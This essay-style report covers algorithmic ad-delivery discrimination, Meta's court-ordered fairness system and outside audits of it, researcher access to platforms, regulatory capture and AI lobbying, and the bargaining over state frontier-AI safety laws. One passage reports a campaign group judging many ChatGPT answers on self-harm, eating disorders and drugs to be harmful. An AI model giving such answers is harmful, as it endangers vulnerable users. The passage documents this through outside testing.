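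In 2019, Muhammad Ali, Piotr Sapiezynski and colleagues found a way to detect when an advertising platform skews who sees an ad. They bought ads with the same target audience and settings and varied only the content, so any difference in who saw them came from the platform, not the advertiser. One set of ads for lumber industry jobs went to an audience that was 90 percent male. Later studies with paired ads also found skewed delivery in employment and education advertising, which may break anti-discrimination law.

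Sapiezynski and colleagues also tested the replacement audience tool and found that it was still biased. Even without data on users' sex, an algorithm that selects people who resemble a mostly female group of customers can identify women through the pages that mostly women follow. Facebook could therefore comply with the 2019 settlement without changing the outcome much.

The federal government was pursuing its own case. The Department of Housing and Urban Development, which enforces the Act, had filed a complaint in August 2018 that covered both targeting and delivery, and it issued a charge in March 2019. Facebook chose to have a federal court decide the case. That obliged the Justice Department to sue, but the two sides postponed the deadline while they negotiated. The Justice Department filed both its lawsuit and its settlement with Meta on June 21, 2022.

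### The Variance Reduction System

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Settlement Agreement* (2022) required Meta to stop using Special Ad Audience for housing ads by the end of that year. Meta denied liability and paid a civil penalty of $115,054, which was the legal maximum but a trivial sum for the company. Meta also had to build a system to reduce the skew in ad delivery, which was more demanding than paying the penalty.

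The agreement did not specify by how much. The two sides had until December 2022 to agree on targets. If they failed, the agreement would become void and the government could continue its lawsuit. This gave Meta a reason to accept meaningful targets and the government a reason not to ask for impossible ones. After a short extension, they agreed on targets in January 2023.

The Variance Reduction System (VRS) compares two groups of people. The eligible audience consists of the users who fit the advertiser's targeting and have seen any ad on Meta's platforms in the last 30 days, with each user weighted by how many ads they saw. The actual audience consists of those who saw the housing ad. For each demographic group g, let E be the group's share of the eligible audience's ad views and D its share of the views of this particular ad. Then:

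Variance = ½ × the sum over all groups of |E − D|

If men and women each account for half of the eligible views, but men account for 40 percent of the ad's views and women for 60 percent, the variance is ½ × (10 + 10), or 10 percent. That is the share of the ad's views that would have to move from women to men to match the eligible audience.

Meta takes users' sex from their profiles. It doesn't ask about race, so it estimates race from surname and neighbourhood, using a statistical method based on census data. Once enough people have seen an ad, the system measures the variance and adjusts the advertiser's bids to change which auctions the ad wins, and it keeps doing so for as long as the ad runs. Meta adds random noise to the racial totals so that nobody can work out an individual's race from them. *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* (Austin, 2023) announced the launch for US housing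 ads in January. By October, Meta had extended the system to employment and credit ads, which the settlement did not require.

The targets are for coverage, the percentage of housing ads with a variance of no more than 10 percent or 5 percent. They rose in three stages over 2023, according to a U.S. Department of Justice letter to the court (2023). The table shows the first and last stages for ads with more than 1,000 views, and the results that Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024) confirmed for May to August 2024.

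| Measure | Target, April 2023 | Target, December 2023 | Result, May–August 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex, variance at most 10% | 82.6% | 91.7% | 95.1% |
| Sex, at most 5% | 73.2% | 84.5% | 89.0% |
| Race, at most 10% | 72.2% | 81.0% | 85.5% |
| Race, at most 5% | 54.3% | 61.0% | 68.8% |

Meta beat every target. The settlement called for an independent reviewer, and Meta proposed and paid Guidehouse, a consulting firm, with the Justice Department's consent. Guidehouse recalculated the coverage from totals that Meta supplied for each ad. Its figures matched Meta's exactly, which confirms Meta's arithmetic but not the totals.

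Besides redoing the calculations, Guidehouse created artificial data to check how Meta sampled users and estimated race. It found that coverage was sensitive to the level of certainty required before the method assigns someone to a racial group, and that some of Meta's samples of eligible users were smaller than they should have been. It concluded that the sampling problem was too minor to change the verdict and that Meta's threshold for assigning race was reasonable. But as Imana and colleagues note, Guidehouse bought no test ads and received no information about what the ads cost.

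### What outsiders found when they tested the repair

Imana and colleagues bought test ads and ran each one twice, once labelled as a housing ad, which switches VRS on, and once without the label. Advertisers must label real housing ads, so the researchers used ads for hair products, golf, universities, insurance and financial services, most of which they expected to skew towards one group. Each ad ran for 24 hours on a $20 budget. The audiences came from North Carolina's voter records and contained equal numbers of Black and white men and women. Six ads, two characteristics (race and sex) and three repetitions gave 36 pairs.

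VRS reduced the racial variance from above 10 percent to below 10 percent in all 18 pairs that measured race, and to below 5 percent in 15 of them. Variance by sex was already below 5 percent in 15 of 18 pairs, so there was less to correct. These results were the first independent confirmation that the system reduced skew as intended.

The confirmation is a little weaker than it looks, because outsiders can't see the eligible audience that Meta uses as its baseline. The researchers estimated that baseline by averaging the delivery of the ads that had VRS switched on. Those ads will be close to their own average whatever the true baseline is.

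Ads with VRS also reached 9.8 percent fewer people on average, and reaching 1,000 people cost 12 percent more. The hair-product ad normally went disproportionately to Black women. In four of its six comparisons, VRS evened out the audience by showing the ad to fewer people in both groups, which researchers call levelling down. If the ad had been for an apartment, nobody would have gained from this. The researchers also tried splitting an ad's budget, which reached more people in every group at a lower cost than VRS. The losses therefore come from how Meta built the system rather than from fairness itself.

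The settlement's measure permits some of this. It counts views instead of people, so an ad that 100 men see once each and one woman sees 100 times has no variance between the sexes. It also counts ads equally, regardless of size. The 81 percent target for race leaves 19 percent of ads exempt, and the agreement would have allowed Meta to exempt the largest ones. Imana and colleagues found that in a sample of 32,867 political ads, the largest 19 percent accounted for 78.9 percent of all views. Views of housing ads may be distributed differently, and nothing indicates that Meta chose its exemptions this way.

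The study's findings on employment and credit ads are the best evidence of what the legal duty added. The researchers ran the hair-product ad again, labeled as an employment ad and as a credit ad. Meta says the same system works on housing, employment and credit ads, but the targets bind the company only for housing.

| How the researchers labelled the ad | Share of views by Black users |
|---|---|
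| No label, VRS off | 60–65% |
| Credit or employment | 55–60% |
| Housing | 43–44% |

The company, the fault and the technology were the same in each case, but the voluntary version did much less. The test used one ad with three repetitions per label, so the exact sizes are uncertain. But the pattern fits the rest of the record, in which Facebook repeatedly promised to fix its ads and outsiders kept finding that it hadn't.

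Microsoft and Face++ had no legal duty to improve, and probably improved so much because it was good for business. Face analysis that works on everyone is a better product, and customers can choose between competitors once their error rates are published side by side. By contrast, correcting ad delivery makes ads more expensive and overrides the predictions that Meta's advertising business relies on. A published test may be enough when the fix also improves the product, but a fix that costs the company money seems to need pressure from a regulator. Two cases can't establish a rule, and IBM is an exception, since it had the same commercial incentive as Microsoft and still misclassified one in six darker-skinned women.

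### How the settlement ended

The agreement had a fixed term ending on June 27, 2026. The court docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc*, last updated in November 2025, had no entry after January 2023. By that update, neither side had asked the court to end the agreement early or extend it. Unless either did so in the remaining months, Meta's duties to run VRS and report every four months ended on June 27, 2026. It is unclear whether Meta has kept the system for housing ads since.

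The Fair Housing Act still applies to Meta. But the Justice Department gave up the claims in its 2022 complaint when VRS began operating, so it would need to bring a new case about later conduct. Now that the reports have ended, the evidence would probably have to come from outside tests or a new federal investigation.

### Why companies restrict researchers

Such tests depend on access. Imana and colleagues used only what any paying advertiser can, so Meta could not easily have stopped them without turning away customers. But the method is laborious. Meta doesn't tell advertisers the race of the people who saw an ad, so the researchers arranged their audiences so that a viewer's location revealed it. They could do that because North Carolina, unlike most states, publishes its voters' race.

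Other methods need the platform's cooperation, or at least its tolerance, and companies and researchers have often clashed over them. Researchers at New York University asked volunteers to install a browser extension that copied the political ads Facebook showed them. Facebook disabled the researchers' accounts in August 2021. It said the extension collected data about people who had not consented, and cited a privacy order that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had imposed on it. The FTC replied that the order did not prevent research in the public interest.

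The FTC's answer removed the legal excuse, but the general worry about privacy remained. The Cambridge Analytica scandal, which had led to that order, began with an academic who collected Facebook users' data through a quiz app and passed it to a political consultancy. A company also can't easily tell a researcher's automated accounts from a fraudster's. In the housing settlement, the noise that Meta added to racial totals protected individuals but made the totals harder to verify. Yet privacy can't explain everything that Meta withheld. Advertisers don't learn how VRS changed their bids or what that cost them, and Meta could tell each advertiser the effect on its own spending without exposing any user.

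In the United States, researchers mostly have to get a company's permission or work without it, whereas the European Union has made access a legal right. Its Digital Services Act lets approved researchers request data from the largest platforms to study risks to the public. Since October 2025, that right has extended to data the platforms do not publish. A platform can ask the regulator to amend a request that would endanger its security or trade secrets, but the regulator decides. In December 2025, the European Commission fined X €120 million, in part for obstructing researchers' access to public data.

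### Published tests in 2025 and 2026

The study of VRS appeared in June 2025, a year before the settlement's term was due to end. In *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery*, written for the advocacy group Upturn, Ebadolahi (2025) turned it into a short list of minimum standards. For example, a platform should count people instead of views, cover large advertisers as well as small ones, and release enough data for an independent audit. Besides race and sex, the standards include characteristics such as disability and national origin, which the Act covers but VRS does not. The researchers had addressed most of their recommendations to Meta and future regulators, while Ebadolahi wrote for lawyers and enforcement agencies, in effect looking for someone who could enforce them.

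Chatbots are harder to test than ads or face analysis, because the same question can get a different answer each time and the developer may change the model at any time. In August 2025 the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, published a test of how ChatGPT answers questions about self-harm, eating disorders and drugs, and judged 53 percent of 1,200 responses harmful. OpenAI announced parental controls a few weeks later, but the more likely cause was a lawsuit that Adam Raine's parents had filed against the company in the meantime over their son's death.

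The group tested again in October, putting the same 120 prompts to OpenAI's new model, GPT-5, and to its predecessor, GPT-4o. It judged 43 percent of the older model's answers harmful and 53 percent of the newer one's. The difference was 11 answers, which chance might explain, but the result doesn't show an improvement. OpenAI objected that the group had used its interface for software developers, which lacks some of the protections in the ChatGPT app. Amazon had made a similar complaint about testing of Rekognition six years earlier. Governments and specialist evaluators avoid some of these arguments by testing frontier models under agreements with the developers, but a campaign group usually has to test whatever version it can reach.

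## How industry influences regulators, and what a third party changes

Developers generally have easier access to the officials who write the rules than outside testers have to the developers' systems. Much of the contact between developers and officials is useful, but it can also lead to regulatory capture. Tripartism, a proposal to bring public interest groups into regulation, began as a response to that danger.

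### What counts as capture

In *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) count a policy as regulatory capture only if it goes against the public interest and industry influence caused it. This excludes bad laws that legislators thought up themselves and good laws that companies lobbied for. Economists originally had in mind established firms that welcome strict rules, such as licences, because the rules keep competitors out. Researchers now also use the term when companies get rules weakened or blocked.

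The definition is clear but hard to apply, because people disagree about what the public interest requires. When Wei and colleagues asked experts what AI regulation should achieve, the experts named 14 goals, including preventing harm, innovation, privacy and legal certainty. Someone who cares most about innovation could see a strict law as the result of capture, even if someone else considers that law long overdue.

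### What experts said about the channels of influence

The researchers held 17 interviews in January and February 2024, mostly with Americans, including a congressional staffer, academics and people from think tanks and advocacy groups. None of the interviewees worked for a company that develops general-purpose AI. The interviewer showed them a list of ways industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most at the time.

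| Channel | Interviews, out of 17 | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the terms of debate | 15 | Arguing that regulation would lose the United States a race with China |
| Advocacy, including lobbying | 13 | Private meetings and dinners with officials |
| Influence on academics | 10 | Funding laboratories that also need the companies' computing power |
| Managing information | 9 | Publishing little about how OpenAI made GPT-4 |
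| Status | 7 | Politicians wanting to be seen with a famous chief executive |
| Influence on the media | 7 | Sponsored articles and jointly hosted events |
| Donations and gifts | 4 | An investment firm's promise to fund candidates who oppose regulation |

A company can influence regulation before anyone has drafted a rule by setting the terms of debate. It can hold workshops for officials on which risks matter, publish a safety policy that legislators then take as their starting point, or shift the debate to technical details. A former congressional staffer compared this last tactic to debating the military about its own statistics. The company knows the numbers better and can always produce more, so the staffer feels the argument is lost from the start.

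The experts disagreed about job moves between government and industry. Some saw no great problem yet, while others expected one as soon as there were rules to interpret, because companies would want to hire the people who wrote the rules. Two experts brought up Cédric O, a former French minister for digital affairs who joined the developer Mistral and lobbied for an exemption from the EU's AI Act that would have helped the company.

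These counts show which channels the experts considered important, but not how often companies use each one or whether it works. Showing people a list also makes them more likely to mention what is on it. The low count for donations predates the large AI election funds of 2025 and 2026. Most of the experts did not think industry had captured American AI policy, although many worried about how much influence it had. Most also feared that capture would produce weak rules or none at all. Only three discussed companies using regulation against competitors.

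### What a hundred news articles add

Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture*, looked for capture in news coverage instead. They listed 27 mechanisms in five categories, from lobbying and bribery to exaggerating what a technology can do, and marked each one they found in 100 articles. Seventy-five were Reuters reports published around four events: the final negotiations on the EU's AI Act and the international AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France. The other 25 came from the researchers' own collection. The researchers found 249 instances of the mechanisms. Apart from efforts to shape public debate, the most common category was evading the law, for example by ignoring copyright or privacy rules or interpreting them in a self-serving way.

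The totals depend heavily on which articles the researchers chose. Lobbying appeared in 40 percent of the articles from their own collection but only 3 percent of those from Reuters. Companies surely lobbied more around the AI Act than the Reuters coverage shows, but they did it in private meetings, which reporters seldom see. A count of news articles measures what journalists report, so it overrepresents public statements.

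The results also depend on judgement. Two people read each of the 100 articles separately. They chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 articles and had none in common for 35. They then discussed every disagreement until they reached a consensus or dropped the label. This is a reasonable procedure, but another team might have settled on quite different numbers. Some labels also assume that an argument serves capture. The researchers recorded "regulation stifles innovation", which they found in 16 articles, as a narrative that rationalises capture, even though regulation sometimes does stifle innovation.

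Birhane and colleagues state that their results cannot show any effect on regulation. They still conclude that policymakers should treat capture as an emergency, which goes further than their data can support. The study does offer a fuller list of things to look for, including several, such as retaliation against critics, that a search of lobbying records would miss. To show an effect on policy, researchers would have to compare drafts of a rule before and after companies intervened, and find out what officials would otherwise have done.

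### Why cooperation and capture grow from the same conditions

Officials who kept companies at a distance to avoid capture would lose the benefits of cooperating with them. *Cooperation, Deterrence, and the Ecology of Regulatory Enforcement*, by the political scientist John Scholz, explains why with a game about air pollution. The firm can work towards the purpose of the rules or evade them, and the regulator can be flexible about technicalities or enforce every rule to the letter. The table gives the sulphur removed each year, which the regulator cares about, and the firm's costs.

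| | Flexible regulator | Strict regulator |
|---|---|---|
| Firm cooperates | 100 tons, $2 million | 125 tons, $4 million |
| Firm evades | 50 tons, $1 million | 75 tons, $3 million |

If a firm and a regulator meet only once, the firm saves $1 million by evading, whatever the regulator does. The regulator gets 25 more tons by being strict, whatever the firm does. The regulator therefore ends up with 75 tons and the firm with a $3 million cost, although both would prefer 100 tons and $2 million.

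Repeated dealings can solve this problem, because each side can punish the other next time. If the firm evades once and the regulator is strict in every later year, the firm saves $1 million in the first year and pays an extra $1 million in each later year. If it values each year at a fraction d of the one before, the later losses add up to d/(1 − d) million dollars, which is more than it saved whenever d is above one half. The regulator's threshold, calculated in tons, is also one half. The fraction d is lower if a player is impatient or doubts that the two will meet again, so cooperation needs a lasting relationship.

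Repeated contact between officials and companies also makes corruption easier. An official who sees the same managers every year has time to learn whom to trust with a bribe and can collect it repeatedly. More often, the official comes to see things as the managers do. *Responsive Regulation* (Ayres and Braithwaite, 1992) cites a study of 96 Australian agencies, which prosecuted less when they oversaw few companies in a single industry, sent the same inspectors back and recruited inspectors from that industry. Healthy cooperation and capture would explain these findings equally well. Rotating inspectors makes both harder. Frontier AI has only a handful of leading developers, and the same officials deal with them repeatedly, so we should expect some cooperation and some capture.

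### How some capture can be desirable

Ayres and Braithwaite extended the game by letting the firm lobby, which in their model makes the regulator care about the firm's outcome as well as its own. A weight *a* measures how much the regulator cares about the firm's outcome, from 0 if it ignores the firm's interests to 1 if it cares about nothing else.

To illustrate with invented scores, each side gets 4 if both cooperate and 3 if neither does. If only one cooperates, it gets 0 and the other gets 5. With a cooperative firm, the regulator values being strict at 5(1 − a) and being flexible at 4, so it prefers to be flexible once a exceeds 0.2. With an evasive firm, it values being strict at 3 and being flexible at 5a, so it keeps punishing evasion until a exceeds 0.6.

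Between 0.2 and 0.6, the regulator treats cooperative firms fairly and still punishes cheats. If the two sides had been stuck in mutual hostility, this much lobbying would raise their combined score from 6 to 8. Ayres and Braithwaite call this efficient capture. Capture can be efficient because the firm's owners and workers belong to society too, and a regulator that ignored them entirely would impose costs for very little benefit.

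Above 0.6, the firm evades and the regulator tolerates it. The combined score falls to 5, which is worse than under open hostility. The firm's own score, however, is 5 rather than the 4 it gets from cooperation, so it prefers this outcome and will lobby for it if lobbying is cheap enough. With other scores, the desirable range can disappear, because the regulator starts to tolerate evasion before it stops wanting to be harsh with cooperative firms.

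### What an informed third party changes

Tripartism is meant to make harmful influence over a regulator not worth a firm's effort. Ayres and Braithwaite would let a public interest group see all the information the regulator has, take part in its negotiations with the firm, and sue or prosecute as the regulator can. If the regulator then ignored evasion, the group could take the firm to court. With three such groups, the firm would have to win over four bodies instead of one, for no greater reward from cheating. If it did win over all the existing groups, their disappointed members could replace the leaders or start a new group.

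Advocacy groups have interests of their own. A group that raises money through conflict may lose donors if it becomes reasonable, and its leaders may want a political career. Since any group could sue, a single zealous one could ruin cooperation that was working well. Ayres and Braithwaite took this objection seriously. They cite research by Scholz on workplace safety in 34 American states, which found that enforcement was less effective where workers were more involved. But he measured involvement by complaints per worker, and workers may complain more because enforcement is bad.

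Their answer is that groups behave like zealots mostly because regulators shut them out. A group that can't see whether a firm is cooperating does best by always demanding strict enforcement, since strictness gets more out of the firm whether or not it cooperates. A group with the regulator's information can demand strict enforcement only against firms that cheat. Groups that win real improvements also depend less on symbolic victories to satisfy their members. They cite as evidence the Australian and Swedish trade union federations, which had long held real power and usually preferred cooperation.

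Two union federations are weak evidence for a general rule. The original article, *Tripartism* (1991), described its case as "purely theoretical". A later critique, *Self‐interest and responsive regulation*, argued that Ayres and Braithwaite underestimate how subtly and in how many ways interest groups exert influence, and that their proposals would probably not make regulation serve the general welfare better.

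Someone also has to choose which advocacy group takes part. In the simplest version of tripartism, the state or a council of advocacy organisations does this. California's ballot measure on chatbots shows what can go wrong, although no regulator took part in the talks. Common Sense negotiated without other advocacy groups, and those it left out turned to the legislature, much as rival groups are supposed to do under the theory. They could do so only because the terms were public and the legislature gave them another way to influence the outcome. If an agreement about model testing were confidential, outsiders would not know its terms and would have no other place to challenge them.

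### How much companies spend on lobbying

Lobbying on AI has grown quickly. Washington lobbyists earned almost $130 million from AI-related work in 2025 (Bloomberg Government, 2026, *AI Companies Spend Record Amount on Lobbying*). In the first quarter of 2026 they earned more than $53 million, 36 percent more than a year earlier (Oprysko, 2026, *K-Street AI Spending Boom Fueled by Startups and Big Tech*). More than 100 clients had hired AI lobbyists for the first time. The consumer group Public Citizen found that over a quarter of all federal lobbyists worked on AI in 2025, mostly for corporate interests (Moore, 2026, *AI Boom on K Street*).

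Meta spent $26.29 million on lobbying in 2025, more than any other company in any industry, according to *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*. The specialised AI developers still spend much less but are catching up. Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) gives these figures for the second quarter of 2026, except Anthropic's, which is its half-year total minus its first-quarter total.

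| Company | Federal lobbying, April to June 2026 |
|---|---|
| Meta | $5.99 million |
| Google | $3.57 million |
| Microsoft | $2.69 million |
| Anthropic | about $1.97 million |
| OpenAI | $1.2 million |

Anthropic had spent only $360,000 in the first quarter of 2025, according to Fortune (2026). At the start of 2026, these five companies (counting Google as its parent, Alphabet) and the chipmaker Nvidia employed a total of 307 lobbyists.

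The lobbying totals cover everything a company lobbies about, which in Meta's case includes privacy and energy as well as child safety. They also don't show which side a company took. Anthropic's spending rose while it was supporting some safety laws and in open conflict with the White House. Amba Kak, who co-directs the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, said in PYMNTS's *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC* that companies were lobbying as much to deter regulation as to win government support for their industry. The disclosures don't distinguish lobbying for help with data centres from lobbying against a safety law.

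Opponents of the AI companies lobby too, and some are rich. The Recording Industry Association of America paid lobbyists more than $1 million in 2025, and ASCAP, a songwriters' body, paid more than Anthropic did, according to Bloomberg Government. But these groups mainly defend copyright. Organisations that work on civil rights and the risks of AI have far smaller budgets, according to Truthout's *Once a Niche Topic in Federal Lobbying*. Lobbying against the developers therefore arises most reliably where another industry stands to lose money.

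### Election money and the campaign against Alex Bores

Election spending has grown even faster. Leading the Future, the super PAC that opposes state AI laws, said it raised $125 million in 2025, nearly as much as all Washington lobbyists earned from AI that year. Its largest backers were the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Meta separately set aside $65 million for state elections. Two former members of Congress, the Democrat Brad Carson and the Republican Chris Stewart, founded a network called Public First to support candidates who favour AI safeguards. The money for stricter rules also came largely from a developer, Anthropic, which gave the network $20 million in February 2026.

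In November 2025 the super PAC Leading the Future named its first target, Alex Bores, a New York State Assembly member who had sponsored the RAISE Act, a safety law for frontier models. Bores was running for the Manhattan seat in Congress that Jerry Nadler was giving up. By February the super PAC had spent more than $1 million against him. Its advertisements attacked his former job at Palantir, a data company that works for the immigration authorities. That subject was likely to anger Democratic voters much more than a law on AI testing. Bores said he had left Palantir because of its immigration work. He used the attacks to raise money, and a committee linked to Public First spent about $450,000 supporting him.

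Bores lost the Democratic primary on June 23, 2026 to another assemblyman, Micah Lasher (Strauss, 2026, *‘Mensch of Manhattan’ Lasher wins over Bores in fight for Nadler’s seat*). The district is so heavily Democratic that the primary effectively decided who would win the seat in November.

The result doesn't establish that the money beat Bores. CBS News' *Assemblyman Micah Lasher wins crowded Democratic House primary in NY-12* (2026) describes a crowded race, and Lasher had advantages of his own, such as having once worked for Nadler. The attacks also made Bores, a little-known legislator, nationally famous. NPR's *New York primary could forecast future for Democrats* (2026) listed the role of big tech in elections among the issues that divided Democrats that night, so some voters may have supported Bores because of who was attacking him. Estimating the attacks' effect would require polls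 from before and after the advertisements, ideally including some voters who had not seen them.

The campaign may have mattered more to other politicians than to voters in Manhattan. One expert interviewed by Wei and colleagues recalled that many elected officials took Andreessen Horowitz's 2023 promise to fund like-minded candidates as a warning against any regulation of general-purpose AI. Legislators thinking about sponsoring a safety bill now know what happened to Bores, which could deter them whether or not the advertisements changed the result. If they hold back, the super PAC will have influenced policy without spending anything on their races. This influence is almost impossible to measure because it consists of bills nobody introduces. Still, Governor Kathy Hochul signed a revised version of the RAISE Act in December 2025, a month after Leading the Future targeted its sponsor.

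### OpenAI's subpoenas to its critics

Tripartism assumes that advocacy groups have the resources to take part. In 2025 OpenAI sent subpoenas, which are legal demands for documents, to at least seven nonprofits that had criticised it. One was Encode, which had three employees and was working on California's SB 53. In August a sheriff's deputy delivered a subpoena to Encode's lawyer, Nathan Calvin, at his home during dinner. Calvin made this public in October, saying that OpenAI had demanded his private messages with California legislators, students and former OpenAI employees, and that the company was using a lawsuit as a pretext to intimidate its critics.

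In the lawsuit, Elon Musk challenged OpenAI's plan to restructure. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk's position, and that several other groups had opposed the restructuring after Musk sued. OpenAI wanted to know who was funding these groups and whether Musk, who owned a competing AI company, was involved. Kwon added that subpoenas are a normal part of litigation and that deputies often deliver them. Calvin said Musk did not fund Encode.

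Both accounts can be partly right. A company being sued by a competitor has a legitimate reason to ask whether that competitor is funding a public campaign against it, and a group that files a brief in the lawsuit can expect some questions. But it is hard to see what messages about SB 53 could have revealed about Musk's case, and some of the groups, such as the Midas Project, had taken no part in the case. OpenAI's head of mission alignment, Joshua Achiam, wrote publicly that this "doesn't seem great".

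Whatever OpenAI intended, the burden was very uneven, because answering a broad subpoena takes weeks of a lawyer's time, which a group of three people can spare far less easily than OpenAI. The subpoenas didn't prevent SB 53, which became law that September, but they may have made other groups more careful about what they put in writing or more hesitant to support a lawsuit. Ayres and Braithwaite wanted governments to give weaker parties money for technical advisers. Advocacy groups facing companies of this size would also need money for lawyers.

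### The charge that safety advocates seek capture through fear

Some people in the industry think large developers seek regulatory capture by supporting regulation. In 2023 the investor Marc Andreessen compared the campaign for AI regulation to Prohibition, using the economist Bruce Yandle's story of Baptists and bootleggers. The Baptists supported the ban because they sincerely believed alcohol was evil, and the bootleggers supported it because they profited from illegal sales. Andreessen cast people who fear an AI catastrophe as the Baptists and large developers that want the government to shut out their competitors as the bootleggers. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blamed it for a wave of state laws that he said hurt startups.

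Critics extend the charge to the advocates' funders. Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, has paid for much of the work on catastrophic risk from AI. Its main donor, the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, was an early investor in Anthropic. Open Philanthropy also funded the Horizon Institute, which pays the salaries of fellows who work on technology policy in congressional offices and federal agencies. Critics say everyone would call it capture if Google paid for those jobs. Technology companies, including Google and Microsoft, have helped to fund congressional staff in a similar way, and Wei and colleagues list that among the channels of industry influence. It would be inconsistent to worry about one source of funding and ignore the other.

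Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, answered Sacks with a statement stressing the company's cooperation with the Trump administration, according to the Washington Examiner's *AI giant’s lobbyist spending exploded as it clashed with Trump administration*. He also pointed out that Anthropic had supported exempting smaller companies from SB 53 and that startups were among its most important customers. Two of the experts in the 2024 interviews doubted the charge for other reasons. One said regulatory barriers hardly matter because the billion-dollar cost of training a frontier model already keeps newcomers out. The other thought developers had not yet made enough money from AI to care about protecting their markets, which was plausible in early 2024 but no longer is.

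In October 2026, safety groups attacked Anthropic's draft federal bill. This does not fit the strong form of the charge, that these groups work for Anthropic's benefit. If Anthropic had captured them, they would have defended the bill.

A weaker form of the charge is harder to dismiss. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that large companies may want the law to require what they already do, so that they avoid new expense while competitors have to catch up. A company can want this without conspiring with advocates or exaggerating the risks, and even while it sincerely fears its own technology. The people who make the charge have interests too. Andreessen's firm invests in AI companies and helps to fund Leading the Future, and Wei and colleagues question the sincerity of some corporate warnings about capture because of such interests. Regulators need evidence about the systems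 themselves, because knowing who benefits from a fear does not show whether it is justified.

### Why regulators need the industry's knowledge

Companies hold most of that evidence, which is why Wei and colleagues call some industry participation both inevitable and desirable. Their interviewees described companies helping for ordinary reasons. A badly designed rule is expensive to follow, so a firm that expects regulation anyway may prefer that competent people write it. Technically trained staff can also talk legislators out of the most extreme proposals, though whether that is good depends on the proposal.

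Industry influence is hard to manage because companies provide useful and self-serving information together. A former congressional staffer described a hearing to which a cryptocurrency exchange sent former senior officials who had worked on preventing cybercrime. They knew the subject well and gave Congress information it needed, mixed with points that helped their employer. Congress would have been less informed without such witnesses, but it would have been unwise to believe everything they said.

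Most of the experts thought that publishing lists of meetings helps only a little, because the lists don't show whether what a lobbyist said was true. Wei and colleagues put more weight on giving governments and advocacy groups their own technical expertise. They would increase funding for NIST, the federal agency that develops standards for measuring technology, and make it easier for groups outside the industry to take part before a law is first drafted. One European interviewee thought that this early stage might be the most important, because it sets the shape of the law, and that the most powerful companies may also be most involved then. The researchers acknowledged, however, that nobody yet knows how to include more people without making AI policy even slower.

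## How the text of state AI safety laws is bargained over

Influence over a law is easier to trace once a bill exists, because each change leaves a dated version to compare with the last. State bills on frontier models are well suited to this comparison. California's legislature passed SB 1047 in 2024, but Governor Newsom vetoed it. He signed a milder bill, SB 53, in September 2025. New York's RAISE Act followed that December, and Illinois's SB 315 in July 2026. The Massachusetts Senate passed a stricter bill later that month, but the House has not agreed to it. Sponsors in each state borrowed from earlier bills, so a term that one legislature dropped sometimes came back in another.

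| | SB 1047, California (vetoed) | SB 53, California | RAISE Act, New York (as amended) | SB 315, Illinois | Massachusetts Senate text (pending) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Models trained with over 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million | Models over 10^26 operations; main duties only above $500 million in revenue | As in SB 53 | As in SB 53 | Definitions modelled on SB 53 |
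| Releasing a model with unreasonable risk | Forbidden | Not forbidden | Not forbidden | Not forbidden | Not forbidden |
| Deadline for incident reports | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 15 days |
| Outside checks | Annual audit | None | None (accounts differ) | Annual audit from 2028 | Annual audit, plus a risk evaluation every 120 days |
| New right for victims to sue | No | No | No | No | No |
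| Maximum penalty, first and repeat violations | 10%, then 30% of the cost of training compute | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

Only SB 1047 would have made it illegal to release a dangerous model. Later texts also had much lower penalties. SB 1047 allowed a first penalty of up to $100 million for a model with $1 billion of training compute. Under the later texts, a company just above the revenue threshold would pay at most 0.2 percent of its annual revenue for a first violation.

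### What California gave up to get a law

State senator Scott Wiener wrote both California bills. SB 1047 would have required developers to adopt safety protocols before training a model and to build in a way to shut it down, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025). The industry strongly opposed it. In his veto message, Newsom objected that the bill would apply "stringent standards to even the most basic functions" of large systems, as quoted in Route Fifty's *California, New York could become first states to enact laws* (2025).

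SB 53 relies on disclosure. A large developer decides for itself how to manage catastrophic risk, but it must publish its plan and follow it. An earlier version of Wiener's bill required independent audits from 2030 and set the revenue threshold at $100 million. In September 2025 the Assembly committee noted that the audits had been removed and the threshold raised to $500 million "to address opposition concerns". The attorney general also lost the power to change by regulation which developers the law covers. Instead, a state department will send the legislature recommendations every year, and any update will need a new bill.

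The committee's wording shows that opponents obtained these changes, but not which company asked for each one. The San Francisco Public Press, a local news organisation, requested documents about Wiener's contacts with industry. Wiener did not respond, and legislative officials declined to release any. Supporters lobbied too. Anthropic, the only major developer to back SB 53 publicly, spent $200,000 lobbying to influence it.

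Without audits, outsiders have no systematic way to find out whether a developer follows its plan. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that enforcement will depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. It also quotes Newsom as saying that the bill "does a little, not enough".

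### How New York's governor rewrote a bill that had passed

Assembly Member Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes wanted a stronger law than California's. Bores wrote the RAISE Act because he believed companies had not lived up to the spirit of their 2023 promises to the White House. He gave the companies it would affect an early draft in 2024 and another that December, before introducing the bill. Some replied with detailed comments. According to Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch*, Bores said certain Californian venture capital groups offered none and later spent heavily to kill the bill.

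New York's legislature passed the bill in June 2025. A poll put public support at 84 percent, and 73 of the 79 letters that legislators received were in favour. Unlike most governors, New York's can wait until the end of the year to decide on a bill, and then agree to sign it on condition that the legislature changes the law in its next session. The two sides negotiate these changes, called chapter amendments, in private.

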